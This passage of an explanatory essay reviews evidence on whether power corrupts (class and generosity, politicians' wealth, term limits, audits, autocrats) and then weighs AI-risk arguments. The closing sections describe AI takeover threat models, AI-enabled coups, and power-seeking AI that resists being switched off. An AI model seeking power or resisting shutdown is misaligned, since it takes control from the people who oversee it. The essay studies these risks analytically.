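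Even so, a household with money left over at the end of the month, unlike one in debt, can give 2 per cent of its income without going short. Donations therefore measure what people can afford as well as how much they care.

### Misdelivered envelopes

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, found a way to separate the two. They chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Someone in a postal uniform delivered to each household an envelope addressed to a man called Joost, who lived elsewhere. Through the thin paper, people could read a postcard from Joost's grandfather saying that he was sending money.

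Half of the envelopes contained a €5 or €20 note. The others contained a bank-transfer card for €5 or €20, which only Joost could use. The researchers had recorded the numbers on the notes and cards, so they knew which households had sent their envelopes on.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Transfer card | 85.6% | 47.8% |

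The cash envelopes cannot measure generosity alone, because €20 matters more to a poor household. The transfer card removes that difference because it was worthless to anyone but Joost, and posting it took everyone the same few minutes. Rich households still returned far more of the cards, so the temptation to keep money cannot explain the whole gap between rich and poor.

Being short of money can also leave people with less time and attention for a stranger's post. The researchers tested this using the timing of Dutch wages and benefits, which usually arrive near the end of the month. The chance of returning an envelope fell by about 8 percentage points with each week since payday among poor households, but did not change among rich ones. The estimated gap between rich and poor households for transfer cards was 38 points before the researchers accounted for payday and the distance to a postbox.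 After they did, it was 31 points right after payday.

The remaining gap may still reflect strain, since one payday does not undo years of insecurity. The researchers also offered some households €20 for posting an envelope. Only 60 per cent of the poor households did so, compared with 69 per cent of the rich ones. If four in ten poor households did not post a letter even for €20, some of Joost's missing cards probably had little to do with selfishness. Andreoni and colleagues instead take these figures to show that poor households posted more when they stood to gain and rich households posted less. But each group had only about 45 households.

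The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that rich people are generally less helpful, though it tested one kind of help in one city. It is less informative about power, because every household briefly had the same small power over Joost: it could pass on his money or throw it away. The results show how rich and poor people used equal power over a stranger, but they cannot show what having more power would do to either group.

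### A very small average

Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2025) pooled 471 studies of class and prosocial behaviour in a *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis covering more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*). Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with an average correlation of .065.

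Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. The square of .065 is about .004, so differences in class account for about 0.4 per cent of the variance in how prosocial people are. If both measures follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the higher-class person will be more prosocial about 52 per cent of the time.

| Type of result | Correlation with class | Share of variance |
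|---|---|---|
| All results | .065 | 0.42% |
| Real behaviour | .079 | 0.62% |
| Intentions | .039 | 0.15% |
| Public settings | .065 | 0.42% |
| Private settings | .016 | 0.03% |
| Behaviour that people reported | .104 | 1.08% |
| Behaviour that researchers observed | .016 | 0.03% |

The last two rows come from the paper's *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality* and qualify the second row, where "real behaviour" includes past acts that people described in surveys. When researchers watched what people did, the link with class was close to zero and not statistically significant.

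Rich people may exaggerate their good deeds, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ratings by parents, teachers and colleagues gave nearly the same correlation as self-ratings. Surveys and laboratory games also measure different acts. Surveys ask about donations and volunteering, which are easier for people with money to spare, while laboratory games usually give everyone the same small sum to divide, so their own wealth matters less.

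The supplement also divides the results by who received the help. The correlation was .082 for help given to or through organisations, .015 for help given to strangers, and −.045 (*p* = .050) for help given to acquaintances, a group that includes colleagues and subordinates. The negative correlation is interesting because these are the people over whom a manager is most likely to have power, but it comes from only 39 of the 1,106 effects and would account for 0.2 per cent of the variance.

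### Replies from the original researchers

Piff and colleagues had said from the start that the pattern would have exceptions, and later papers by members of the group tried to identify when rich people behave worse. Côté, House and Willer (2015) proposed that higher earners are less generous only where inequality is high. Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff (2019) found no evidence for this, and *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* (2023) reports the reverse.

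Kraus and Callaghan (2016) proposed that higher-class people are more generous in public, where generosity improves their reputation, and lower-class people in private. The meta-analysis gives this some support, since the link between class and generosity was stronger in public, much as Zhu and colleagues found for induced power. Batruch and colleagues tested the idea directly by having participants divide raffle tickets with a stranger twice, once anonymously and once with their name and city attached. But the effect of being identified did not differ significantly by class in any of the four countries, although the results were not precise enough to rule out a small difference.

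Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2015) argued that higher-class people are more willing to cheat for themselves, while lower-class people are more willing to cheat for others. Batruch and colleagues found no evidence of this pattern either.

### Culture and money

Stark and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides. They argue that working-class people often have to rely on one another for childcare, repairs and other help, so they learn to see themselves as connected to others and become more willing to help someone in front of them. But having little money makes them less able to help when helping is expensive. On this view, the average is close to zero because the effects of culture and money partly cancel out. Piff recommended the paper for acceptance at the journal, though he may not agree with it.

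When Stark and colleagues reanalysed 245 of the studies in the meta-analysis, the correlation between class and prosocial behaviour was .10 when people did not deal directly with the person they were helping, and .03 when they did. It was highest, at .12, when helping cost money and involved no direct contact. This fits the theory, but the correlation was never negative, and was .02 even when people met face to face and helping cost no money. The reanalysis therefore suggests when higher-class people's greater tendency to help weakens, but it does not support the original claim that they help less.

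Their evidence for the cultural half of the theory is weak. In a German survey, they measured connection to others by how strongly people disagreed that "How my life is going depends on me", which sounds more like a lack of control than connection. Higher-class people scored lower on this measure, and people who scored lower spent less time caring for others. But together these effects amounted to about 11 seconds (0.003 hours) less caring per working day for each unit of class.

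The paper's experiment is more informative about power than about class. Stark and colleagues gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 to share with a partner who had nothing. Some played the dictator game, in which they had complete control over the split, and others played the ultimatum game, in which the partner could veto it. People shared 36 cents on average in the dictator game and 52 cents in the ultimatum game. Stark and colleagues treat the veto as a way to make people feel connected to their partners. A simpler explanation is that people offered more because they could lose the money if their partner rejected a low offer.

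Those who had $2 also shared more than those who had $0.50 (68 cents compared with 20), but they gave a smaller proportion of their money (34 per cent compared with 40).

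## Evidence from politicians and other office-holders

Office-holders have power over other people, which a rich household may not. A mayor, for example, decides which firms get public contracts and whether the village school serves lunch. Office-holders also keep their power for years, and they can gain far more by abusing it than any student in a leader game. But it is hard to find a fair comparison group. Politicians differ from other citizens in ambition, contacts and wealth before they win office, so a gap between the two groups could be due to selection.

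### Three kinds of comparison

Economists look for situations in which chance or a rule determines who holds an office, or how much the holder can get away with.

One such situation is a close election. Suppose a candidate wins by 40 votes. Rain in one district could have reversed the result, and both candidates wanted the office. Across many such races, the narrow winners should resemble the narrow losers in everything except holding office. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot an outcome, such as later wealth, against the margin of victory or defeat, fit a line on each side of zero and measure the jump between the two lines. Very close races are rare, so researchers must accept a small sample or include wider margins, where the winners may have been stronger candidates.

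Term limits and random audits instead vary the constraints on people who already hold the same office. A mayor who can run again risks losing votes, and a mayor who expects an audit has more reason to fear prosecution.

| Design | Who is compared | What it can largely rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close election | Narrow winners and narrow losers | Selection among candidates | Change, disinhibition and opportunity |
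| Term limit | Mayors who can and cannot run again | The effect of simply holding the office | Effects of longer experience |
| Random audit | Places with and without an earlier audit | Differences between the places | Whether power had already changed the officials |

### Winners and runners-up in India

Since 2003, candidates for Indian state assemblies have had to declare their family's assets and debts. Anyone who runs in two successive elections leaves a record of how their wealth changed in between. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) found that winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster than those of runners-up.

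Schulz's thesis, *Essays in Finance and Economics* (2014), contains a version of the study that covers 570 contests in 24 states where both the winner and the runner-up ran again. The median candidate in each group started with about $76,000. By the next election, winners had about 17 per cent more than runners-up who had started with the same amount. The gap was similar in races with margins below 10, 5 or 3 percentage points.

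The jump at a margin of zero is less certain. Schulz estimates it at about 4.5 per cent a year using races within five points, but this is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. A standard method for choosing which races to include gives a similar figure that is not significant even at that level.

Differences between winners are more informative. In four states with a reputation for corruption, the jump was more than 10 per cent a year, while there was none in the other states. Ministers' assets grew over 12 per cent a year faster than those of other winners, although their official salaries were only slightly higher. Ministers might just be better at making money, so Schulz also compared them with former ministers who had won their seats but whose party was out of government. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the office, and the sitting ministers' assets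 still grew about 5 per cent a year faster.

The Indian state of Bihar provided another test when its election of February 2005 left no party able to form a government and voters went back to the polls that autumn. In 130 constituencies, the same two candidates took the top two places both times. When the first result was within five points, the original winner won again 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Schulz compared 25 candidates who lost the first election and won the second with 26 who did the reverse. The eventual winners' assets grew by 29 per cent a year and the eventual losers' by 16 per cent. Everyone in the comparison had won once and lost once, so differences in political talent are an unlikely explanation. But the groups were small, and in the 11 constituencies where both rivals were in the comparison, the gap was about 6 points and not statistically significant.

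These figures rely on what politicians chose to declare, so a bribe held in a cousin's name would not appear. They also cover only people who ran again. Schulz argues that this makes the estimates too low, because runners-up who lost money could not afford another campaign. However, runners-up who did well in business may have lost interest in politics, which would make the estimates too high. The gap also depends on how the losers fare, and part of the large advantage for re-elected incumbents arose because defeated incumbents did badly.

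Bhavnani, in *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, reached a similar estimate of 4 to 6 per cent a year from an overlapping set of declarations, but called the results "arguably modest and statistically fragile". He estimated that 4 to 9 per cent of winners gained more than they could have earned legitimately. Most of the rest may have done nothing illegal. Schulz reports that Eggers and Hainmueller, studying Britain, found that Conservative members of parliament profited from office but Labour members did not, and that the money came mainly from lawful company directorships after they left office.

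Even where the money was corrupt, office may not have corrupted the winner, since some runners-up might have sold contracts just as readily if they had had any to sell. Ministers and winners in corrupt states gained more, as the opportunity account predicts. Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, found something similar among elite Indian civil servants on fixed salaries. After a transfer to an important ministry, the annual growth in the value of their assets was 10 per cent higher. Because the study follows the same officials over time, their fixed traits cannot explain the rise. But transfers are not random, and an official with rising connections might gain both a better post and more money.

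Comparisons based on close elections can also mislead when the sample is small. *Do Female Leaders Reduce Corruption?*, a working paper based on two decades of close races between men and women in Brazil, found that electing a woman had no effect on corruption. An apparent effect showed up only in a small group of municipalities with early audits, where the share of incumbents also differed sharply between the men and the women.

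### Mayors who cannot run again

Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms. In 2003, the federal government began sending auditors to municipalities chosen by public lottery. In one town, the auditors found that officials had advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had applied in time.

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 municipalities to work out what share of the audited money was lost to rigged contracts, theft and overcharging. The share was 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors, which they report as a 27 per cent reduction. The table shows how the gap changes depending on which first-term mayors are compared. The intervals are approximate and come from the published standard errors.

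| First-term mayors compared with second-term mayors | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without adjustment | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.7 |
| All, adjusted for the mayor and the municipality | 2.7 | 0.5 to 4.9 |
| Adjusted for the margin of the previous election | 3.9 | 0.2 to 7.6 |
| Those likely to win re-election | 3.4 | −0.1 to 6.9 |
| Those who had been mayor before | 3.8 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
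| Those who had been mayor or a local legislator before | 2.7 | −0.6 to 6.0 |

The third row accounts for differences between towns by comparing those where the incumbent narrowly won with those where the incumbent narrowly lost. The fourth accounts for the possibility that re-elected mayors are better at both campaigning and stealing.

Experience is the most important rival explanation, because second-term mayors have held power for four more years. If power gradually corrupts people, these mayors should steal more even if they do not care about re-election. To test this, the last two rows compare them with first-term mayors who had held office earlier. The gap does not shrink, although the interval in the final row includes zero. Someone who returns after years away might also have lost old contacts or recovered from any effects of power.

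Ferraz and Finan offer two more reasons to doubt that experience explains the gap. First, second-term mayors were no worse on violations that voters rarely notice, such as using health money to pay teachers. Mayors who had become generally careless about rules should have done worse there too, though this is only a weak test because the category includes honest mistakes, such as badly stored medicine. Second, the gap was 9 points in towns without local media but close to zero in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. That pattern is hard to explain by experience alone. It is also slightly awkward for the idea that voters discipline mayors, since voters without local news should find theft harder to punish. Perhaps journalists and prosecutors restrain even mayors who aren't facing re-election.

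A reform in Chile allows a cleaner test. It introduced term limits retroactively, so a third of mayors learned partway through a term that they could not run again. Hélie, an economist in Lyon, used purchasing records from 2016 to 2024 to track discretionary and opaque spending, and found that these indicators of misuse rose when mayors lost the chance of re-election. The indicators are indirect, because a purchase without open bidding can be honest. Still, because the reform did not change the mayors' character or experience, the design separates the effect of accountability from those of selection and experience, which the Brazilian comparison can do only by adjustment.

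Researchers disagree about how strong the effect in Brazil is. *The corruption-enhancing role of re-election incentives?* (2009) also used the audit reports and found no evidence that first-term mayors limit their corruption to win re-election. It suggests that the prospect of re-election does little to deter corruption when theft is very profitable and detection unlikely. In a more recent thesis, Sales used a language model to classify many more reports than people had coded by hand. As in Ferraz and Finan's study, the results pointed towards less corruption among mayors who could run again, but the effects were smaller and only one of three measures was significant. The direction of Ferraz and Finan's result is therefore more believable than its size.

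Term limits also remove entrenched mayors, so this evidence doesn't show that they increase corruption overall. Rodriguez (2025), in *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption*, studied Portugal's 2013 elections, when the law barred some mayors from running again. The analysis suggests a large decrease in corruption among career public servants.

### Whether audits reduce corruption

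The Brazilian lottery eventually picked some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities on their second or later audit with those on their first. Both groups faced the same chance of selection in a given round, so the earlier audit is the only systematic difference between them. Municipalities with an earlier audit had about 8 per cent fewer corrupt acts.

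The audits probably reduced corruption by making mayors fear legal action. An earlier audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, although such cases remained rare. In Avis and colleagues' mathematical model of mayors' decisions, the expected legal consequences account for 72 per cent of the reduction. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a simpler comparison supports it. When auditors visited a neighbouring municipality, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent in places with an AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent in places with local television. Places without local media showed no such effect. Mayors seem to have become more careful after hearing about other mayors' trouble. The 8 per cent figure is therefore probably too low, because mayors in some of the places awaiting their first audit had already become more careful.

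Mayors may have learned to hide theft better, which would lower the count of irregularities used as the outcome. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The total amount stolen is harder to measure. Ferraz and Finan's figures imply that about 6 per cent of audited money went missing, while Avis and colleagues put the share at 30 per cent in a sample of reports. The two studies classified irregularities differently and cover different years, so comparisons within one study are safer than claims about how much mayors steal.

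Avis and colleagues describe several other experiments with similar results:

- In Indonesia, Olken (2007) found that about 24 per cent of the money for village projects was missing, and that telling villages to expect a certain audit cut this by 8 percentage points.
- In Brazil, Zamboni and Litschig (2015) studied 120 municipalities that had a year's warning that 30 of them would face an audit. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.
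- In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and colleagues (2015) found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but that the improvement faded by later rounds.

Audits do not work everywhere. Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli (2023), in *Government Audits*, reviewed causal studies and found benefits mostly in countries like Brazil, where the state is neither very weak nor very strong. Their own study of American cities found no effect of additional audits on city finances. According to J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits*, audits in poorer countries were more effective when governments could enforce the law and publicised the results. Audits can also backfire. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2017), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that auditors in Chile ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts,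 and so found twice as many infractions. This discouraged officials from holding auctions, the more transparent method.

Random audits show that office-holders respond to the risk of punishment. The opportunity account predicts this, but the finding is also compatible with power making people greedy, since a greedy mayor would still fear prison. The improvement in Puerto Rico faded, which suggests that audits deter officials for a time but do not reform them. In Brazil and Indonesia, much corruption continued even under supervision.

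### The same manager on different days

Another way to rule out selection is to compare the same people on days when they feel more and less powerful. *Heavy Is the Head that Wears the Crown* (Foulk et al., 2018) did this with managers at work. On some days, the managers did a short task meant to make them feel powerful, and on others they did a neutral one. On the power days, they reported treating colleagues more abusively and thought colleagues had been ruder to them.

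Stable differences in character cannot explain this result, but the study has the usual weaknesses of power priming, since the managers could have guessed its purpose and they rated their own behaviour. Feeling powerful may also make people more willing to admit that they snapped at a colleague. The managers' actual authority was the same every day, so the study tests only the sense of power. A stronger version would have subordinates rate their manager's behaviour without knowing on which days the manager had been primed to feel powerful.

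### Leaders with few constraints

Mayors answer to courts and auditors even when they cannot run again, but national rulers sometimes answer to nobody. Finding a comparison group for national rulers is also much harder.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used the deaths of national leaders to test whether individual leaders affect economic growth. The timing of a death from a heart attack or an accident usually has little to do with the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards suggests that the leader had made a difference. Across 57 such deaths, growth changed more than chance would explain. The effect was concentrated in autocracies and was strongest where the leader had faced the fewest constraints.

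This finding concerns how much leaders differ, not whether power makes them worse. Growth rose after some leaders died and fell after others did. An unconstrained ruler can carry out good policies as well as bad ones, so weak constraints widen the range of outcomes even if power has no effect on character. Economic growth is also a poor measure of conduct, since the economy can boom under a brutal government.

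Identifying which leaders made the difference is much harder. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth. They found that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to that contribution, so an autocrat who ruled through ten good years may mostly have been lucky.

Hereditary monarchy offers a rare way to check for selection effects, because kings did not have to scheme or campaign for the throne. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Historians' judgements of a monarch's ability may be influenced by how the reign turned out, so the study relied on inbreeding. Royal families often married their relatives, and the more inbred monarchs tended to be less able. This variation in ability had little to do with how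 well the country was already doing. States with abler rulers did better where the ruler's power was largely unchecked, but ability made no detectable difference where a parliament constrained the monarch. As with the deaths, the result concerns differences between rulers and is little evidence of what power did to any of them.

One study offers evidence on the harm that a particular ruler can do to a country's institutions. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful assassinations with serious attempts that failed, because a few inches often separate the two. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an attempt. So some autocracies last partly because a specific person holds on to power.

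### What history can and cannot show

People who believe that absolute power corrupts usually point to rulers such as Nero, Stalin and Mao. These few examples are enough to show that, in the worst case, a person without effective constraints can do enormous harm and the people around them may fail to stop it.

Historical cases of tyranny are much weaker evidence of how often power corrupts than of whether it can. Suppose a historian assembled 20 comparable rulers with almost unlimited power and judged 15 of them to be tyrants. Even if the cases were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would run from about 53 to 89 per cent. Such cases are rarely independent. Several communist rulers in Eastern Europe, for example, owed their positions to Stalin and copied his methods, so counting each of them separately would overstate the evidence. The list is also likely to be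 skewed towards tyrants, because mild despots attract few biographers.

Knowing the rate would still not reveal the cause. Many dictators reached power through violence, which would tend to select people willing to use it, and the psychological ratings of autocrats were made after they had ruled. To isolate the effect of power, a historian would need to know two things that nobody can observe: what Stalin would have done as a minister in a country with independent courts, and what a less ruthless Bolshevik would have done in Stalin's place.

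Rulers who start well and become worse look like better evidence for change, but the decline of Nero, the classic example, fits disinhibition and opportunity equally well. Ancient writers praised the early years of his reign and described murder and extravagance later. He became emperor at 16, with the philosopher Seneca and the military commander Burrus as advisers. By 62, Burrus was dead and Seneca had withdrawn from court, so Nero had lost two restraining influences at about the same time as he grew up and gained experience. The main surviving accounts also come from writers who worked after his dynasty had fallen and had little reason to favor it.

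Rulers who gave up power voluntarily do not settle whether power corrupts either. George Washington left office after two terms when he could probably have stayed. That disproves any claim that power corrupts everyone who has it, but Washington was unusual enough to become famous for leaving. He also had to work with Congress and the courts, so he never had the kind of power Stalin had.

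## What arguments about AI take from human evidence

Some arguments about AI concern the people who will control it, such as company executives and heads of government. Human evidence applies to them directly, although few studies have covered anyone with that much power. Other arguments concern AI systems themselves, and applying human evidence to these requires a reason to think that what is true of people will be true of a machine. In the numbered lists below, (H) marks a premise about humans.

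### Corruption as an evolved response

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, gave an evolutionary explanation of corruption in 2008. With a last step that extends it to AI, it runs as follows:

1. (H) Among our ancestors, men who used power to take more mates and feed their own children better left more descendants.
2. (H) People are imperfect liars, so a challenger who sincerely believed he would rule for everyone's good won more support than one who was pretending.
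3. (H) Evolution therefore produced people who honestly want to help the group, but who enjoy power once they have it and come to feel they deserve its rewards.
4. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they will not respond to power like this unless their training teaches them to.

Premise 3 is a version of the change account, and it predicts that even well-meaning people will behave worse after gaining power. Experiments that randomly gave people power found no reliable average effect on prosocial behaviour. Leaders in the economic games did take more money as their options grew, but the larger prize could explain that. These results do not refute the premise, because an afternoon in charge of a few strangers is very different from ruling a tribe, but they leave it without experimental support. The story about our ancestors cannot make up for that, because evolution could just as easily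 have made people ready to take whatever they can get away with, whether or not they have power.

Yudkowsky himself raised another difficulty, which is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian and to stop any one man from rising too far. If chiefs were rare for most of human history, evolution had fewer chances to shape how people behave as chiefs.

The choice between these explanations matters for the fourth step. If people abuse power because of a special evolved response, an AI system might lack that response. If they abuse power because they want things and nobody can stop them, an AI system with goals of its own could do the same.

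Yudkowsky advised that even people who have resisted the temptation of power should avoid holding it unchecked. This advice is easier to defend than the evolutionary story because it makes sense under any of the four explanations.

### Whether power reveals character

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has argued that it may be at least as true to say that power reveals as that it corrupts. Dai suggests that altruism is a mask that people evolved to wear while it is useful and to drop once they are secure. Dai's main example is Mao Zedong, who some people think was a sincere idealist when young. The early Chinese Communist Party also seemed to want democracy, but enormous abuses followed once Mao and the party had power. If Dai is right, choosing well-meaning people to control a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would offer little protection.

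The premise about humans is that most people would seriously harm others for their own ends once they no longer needed anyone's goodwill. This is an extreme form of the disinhibition account. The evidence on small temptations does not support the claim about "most" people. Among leaders who had the most profitable option in the economic games, about 20% to 50% refused to take extra money, even though their choices were anonymous. Most rich households in the Dutch envelope experiment forwarded a stranger's cash. But these people gave up very little by behaving well, and none of them was trying to keep a regime in power.

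Mao's case fits all four explanations. Decades of civil war may have selected for ruthless leaders, and victory removed most of the people who could have restrained him. He may also have sincerely held his ideals and believed that they justified mass killing.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, replied that most people are not evil in the usual sense of wanting to hurt others for its own sake. Barnett thinks people mostly cause harm as a side effect of getting something they want, or by failing to help. The disagreement is partly about what "evil" means, since Dai would call a ruler who killed thousands to stay in power evil whatever the motive.

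They also disagree about a more testable question, whether people become more altruistic as they grow richer. Dai had expected that they would, because they would run out of things to buy for themselves. Barnett doubts that this has happened, even though people are much richer now than they were centuries ago. The research on social class supports Dai only slightly, because the link between class and prosocial behaviour was tiny. These studies also compare richer and poorer people alive today, so they cannot show what anyone would do with the resources of a solar system, the kind of wealth Dai has in mind.

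### Whether a human takeover would be worse

Tom Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, asks whether it would be worse for a person to seize control of the world using AI or for an AI system to seize control itself. Davidson leans towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse. The main steps are:

1. (H) Evolution and everyday life often reward people for being selfish when they can get away with it.
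2. Developers can monitor AI systems much more closely and reward them mostly for good behaviour, so the average AI system will have better values than the average person.
3. (H) People who would seize power are worse than average, and are more likely to have dark-triad traits such as psychopathy.
4. (H) People sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which AI systems are less likely to do.
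5. An AI system that seized power must have failed to learn to accept human control, but it might still have fairly good values.

The case against a human takeover depends most on premise 3. The effect it describes is plausible in direction, but nobody has measured its size. Dark traits correlate only weakly with becoming a leader in ordinary settings, but they could correlate much more strongly with seizing a state.

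The result of the earlier calculation about steep hierarchies depends heavily on the missing number. Suppose that only the 1 person in 10,000 most inclined and able to seize power would ever do so. If this combination of inclination and ability had a correlation of 0.16 with a dark trait, about 7.5 per cent of those people would come from the 2 per cent of the population who score highest on that trait. The share would be about 18 per cent with a correlation of 0.3, and nearly half with a correlation of 0.5.

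Davidson also gives reasons to doubt the conclusion. A dictator who already controlled everything and had plenty to share would have less reason to mistreat people, so someone who was ruthless while gaining power might become kinder. And premise 2 describes models that developers train largely to be helpful, honest and harmless, but future systems may spend far more of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward success rather than kindness.

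Another problem is that we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values. Even if AI systems had better values than humans on average, their values might vary more, and the systems that seized power might be among the worst. Davidson answers that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's rights than on its ultimate goals. If so, an AI takeover would be strong evidence that the system had not learned to cooperate, but weaker evidence that it wanted something terrible.

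That answer should apply to people too. If people who seize power differ from others mainly in their willingness to break rules, then a human takeover is weaker evidence of terrible goals. The argument therefore depends on rule-breaking and cruelty going together more closely in people than in AI systems. Dark-triad traits could plausibly explain the link in people, because psychopathy combines antisocial behaviour with callousness. But AI systems could have a similar link if one training failure damaged both their cooperation and their values.

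### Coups without followers

In a separate report published in 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could let a small group seize power. The core of this concern is:

1. (H) Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them may refuse.
2. AI systems could do much of this work, and whoever controls the systems could make them loyal to one person or a small group.
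3. (H) At least some people with a realistic chance of seizing power would take it, and would rule badly once nobody could remove them.

This argument can succeed even if power never corrupts anyone. It also does not require most people to be selfish or most leaders to have dark traits, because one willing person in the right position would be enough.

The premises that these arguments take from human evidence are well supported. The prison and obedience studies showed how much a harsh regime depends on willing followers. Audits made office-holders only modestly less corrupt, but these officials already faced courts, journalists and police. A ruler whose army and civil service could not disobey would face far fewer restraints than any mayor in these studies. Extrapolating from mayors to such a ruler is uncertain, but history has enough brutal rulers to show that the danger is real.

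If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, their willingness to refuse orders would become one of the few remaining checks on power. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether rank affects refusals in six large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. The researchers gave pairs of models roles such as police captain and police lieutenant, and had one ask the other for something it ought to refuse. Depending on the model, 7.4 to 11.5 per cent of requests succeeded when the requester had the higher rank, and 5.2 to 8.1 per cent when the requester had the lower rank.

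Every model complied slightly more often with a superior, but the exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged compliance, and human annotators agreed with it in only about 80 per cent of cases. Some requests were also trivial, such as asking for a dirty joke. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems would help with a coup.

### Power as a means to other goals

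Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes one of the most detailed cases for worrying about AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith argues that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at important tasks. Giving such systems safe goals may be much harder than building ones that merely seem useful. Some of them might then try to gain power over people, and might keep it permanently.

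None of these steps depends on what power does to people. AI systems might seek power because money, computing hardware and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. For example, an AI system whose goal is to run a factory as productively as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it has no love of power or evolved urge to dominate.

The failed replications of power priming and power posing therefore do not affect this argument. If all the experiments had replicated, we would know more about how people behave when they feel powerful, but not whether control over resources helps an AI system achieve its goals. The findings on decision rights do not help much either, because they concern people who value control for its own sake, while Carlsmith's argument assumes only that AI systems seek power as a means to other goals.

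Human experience bears on a different part of the argument, the step from power being useful to an agent trying to take it. Nearly everyone has goals that a few billion pounds or control of a government would advance, yet very few people attempt a coup. Some have scruples, and others expect to fail or go to prison. So the fact that power is useful is not enough to predict that an agent will try to take it. But a much more capable AI system might expect to succeed, and would then be held back only by whatever scruples its training had given it.

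### Humans as evidence that capable minds can be kind

Human evidence can also support optimism about AI. In 2022 posts, the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that humans are the only generally intelligent agents available for study, and that researchers working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, had neglected them. Over a lifetime, most people come to care about particular things in the world, such as their families, even though their genes cannot specify who their family members will be. Turner and Pope thought learning how this happens could help researchers produce good values in AI systems.

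The premise that some capable people sincerely care about others is very likely true. A few clear examples are enough to show that capable minds *can* be kind, but showing that they usually *will* be kind requires much more, including evidence that human kindness does not depend on features that AI systems lack.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. The essay is a dialogue with an optimist, who points out that almost none of the humans and language models we have seen are ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but thinks that neither group is a good guide to superintelligence.

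The argument starts from the fact that an AI system cannot invent new science or run a company by choosing actions at random. Byrnes thinks there are only two ways it could find the right actions:

- It could imitate skilled humans. Byrnes thinks current language models get almost all their abilities this way, and are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not.
- It could search for whatever actions best achieve a goal. Byrnes thinks systems that do this are ruthless by default. If one of them had the goal of making people happy, for example, it might drug them by force.

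Byrnes expects imitation to fall short of superintelligence, because an imitator cannot go far beyond what people have already done. Developers would then have to rely on AI that searches for actions that achieve goals, and such AI would be ruthless. Humans also pursue goals this way, but evolution gave them social instincts that make them care about each other. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into AI.

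One commenter on the essay objected that a system trained first to imitate people might keep human-like goals while further training made it more capable. People invent things without being ruthless, so a good enough imitator might learn to do the same. Byrnes replied that a system that kept learning on its own for the equivalent of centuries would gradually lose the influence of its original training. The dispute is mainly about how AI systems learn, so studies of human power can't settle it.

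Human evidence is more relevant to the claim that social instincts explain human kindness. Studies of power rarely identify why someone behaved well. A leader who splits money equally may care about the followers, follow a habit of fairness or want to feel like a decent person. The audits suggested that some office-holders behave well because they fear being caught. The more human decency depends on such fears, the less reason it gives us to expect decency from an AI system that nobody can punish.

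### From people to AI systems

Even if researchers established that power makes people behave worse, whether it would do the same to an AI system would depend on why it happens in people.

If power corrupts people through an evolved drive, such as a desire for mates or rank, or through testosterone, there is little reason to expect the same effect in a machine that never evolved and has no hormones. But language models could pick up similar behaviour from human writing. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that models learn from laws, negotiations, political speeches and histories how people act under different power relations. In a situation like those in which people have used coercion, a model may use it too, even without a human drive.

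AI models learn from what people have written about power as well as from records of how powerful people behaved. Their training text includes decades of textbooks, news articles and talks that presented the Stanford Prison Experiment and power posing as established science. A model could therefore behave as if power corrupts because so many people have written that it does.

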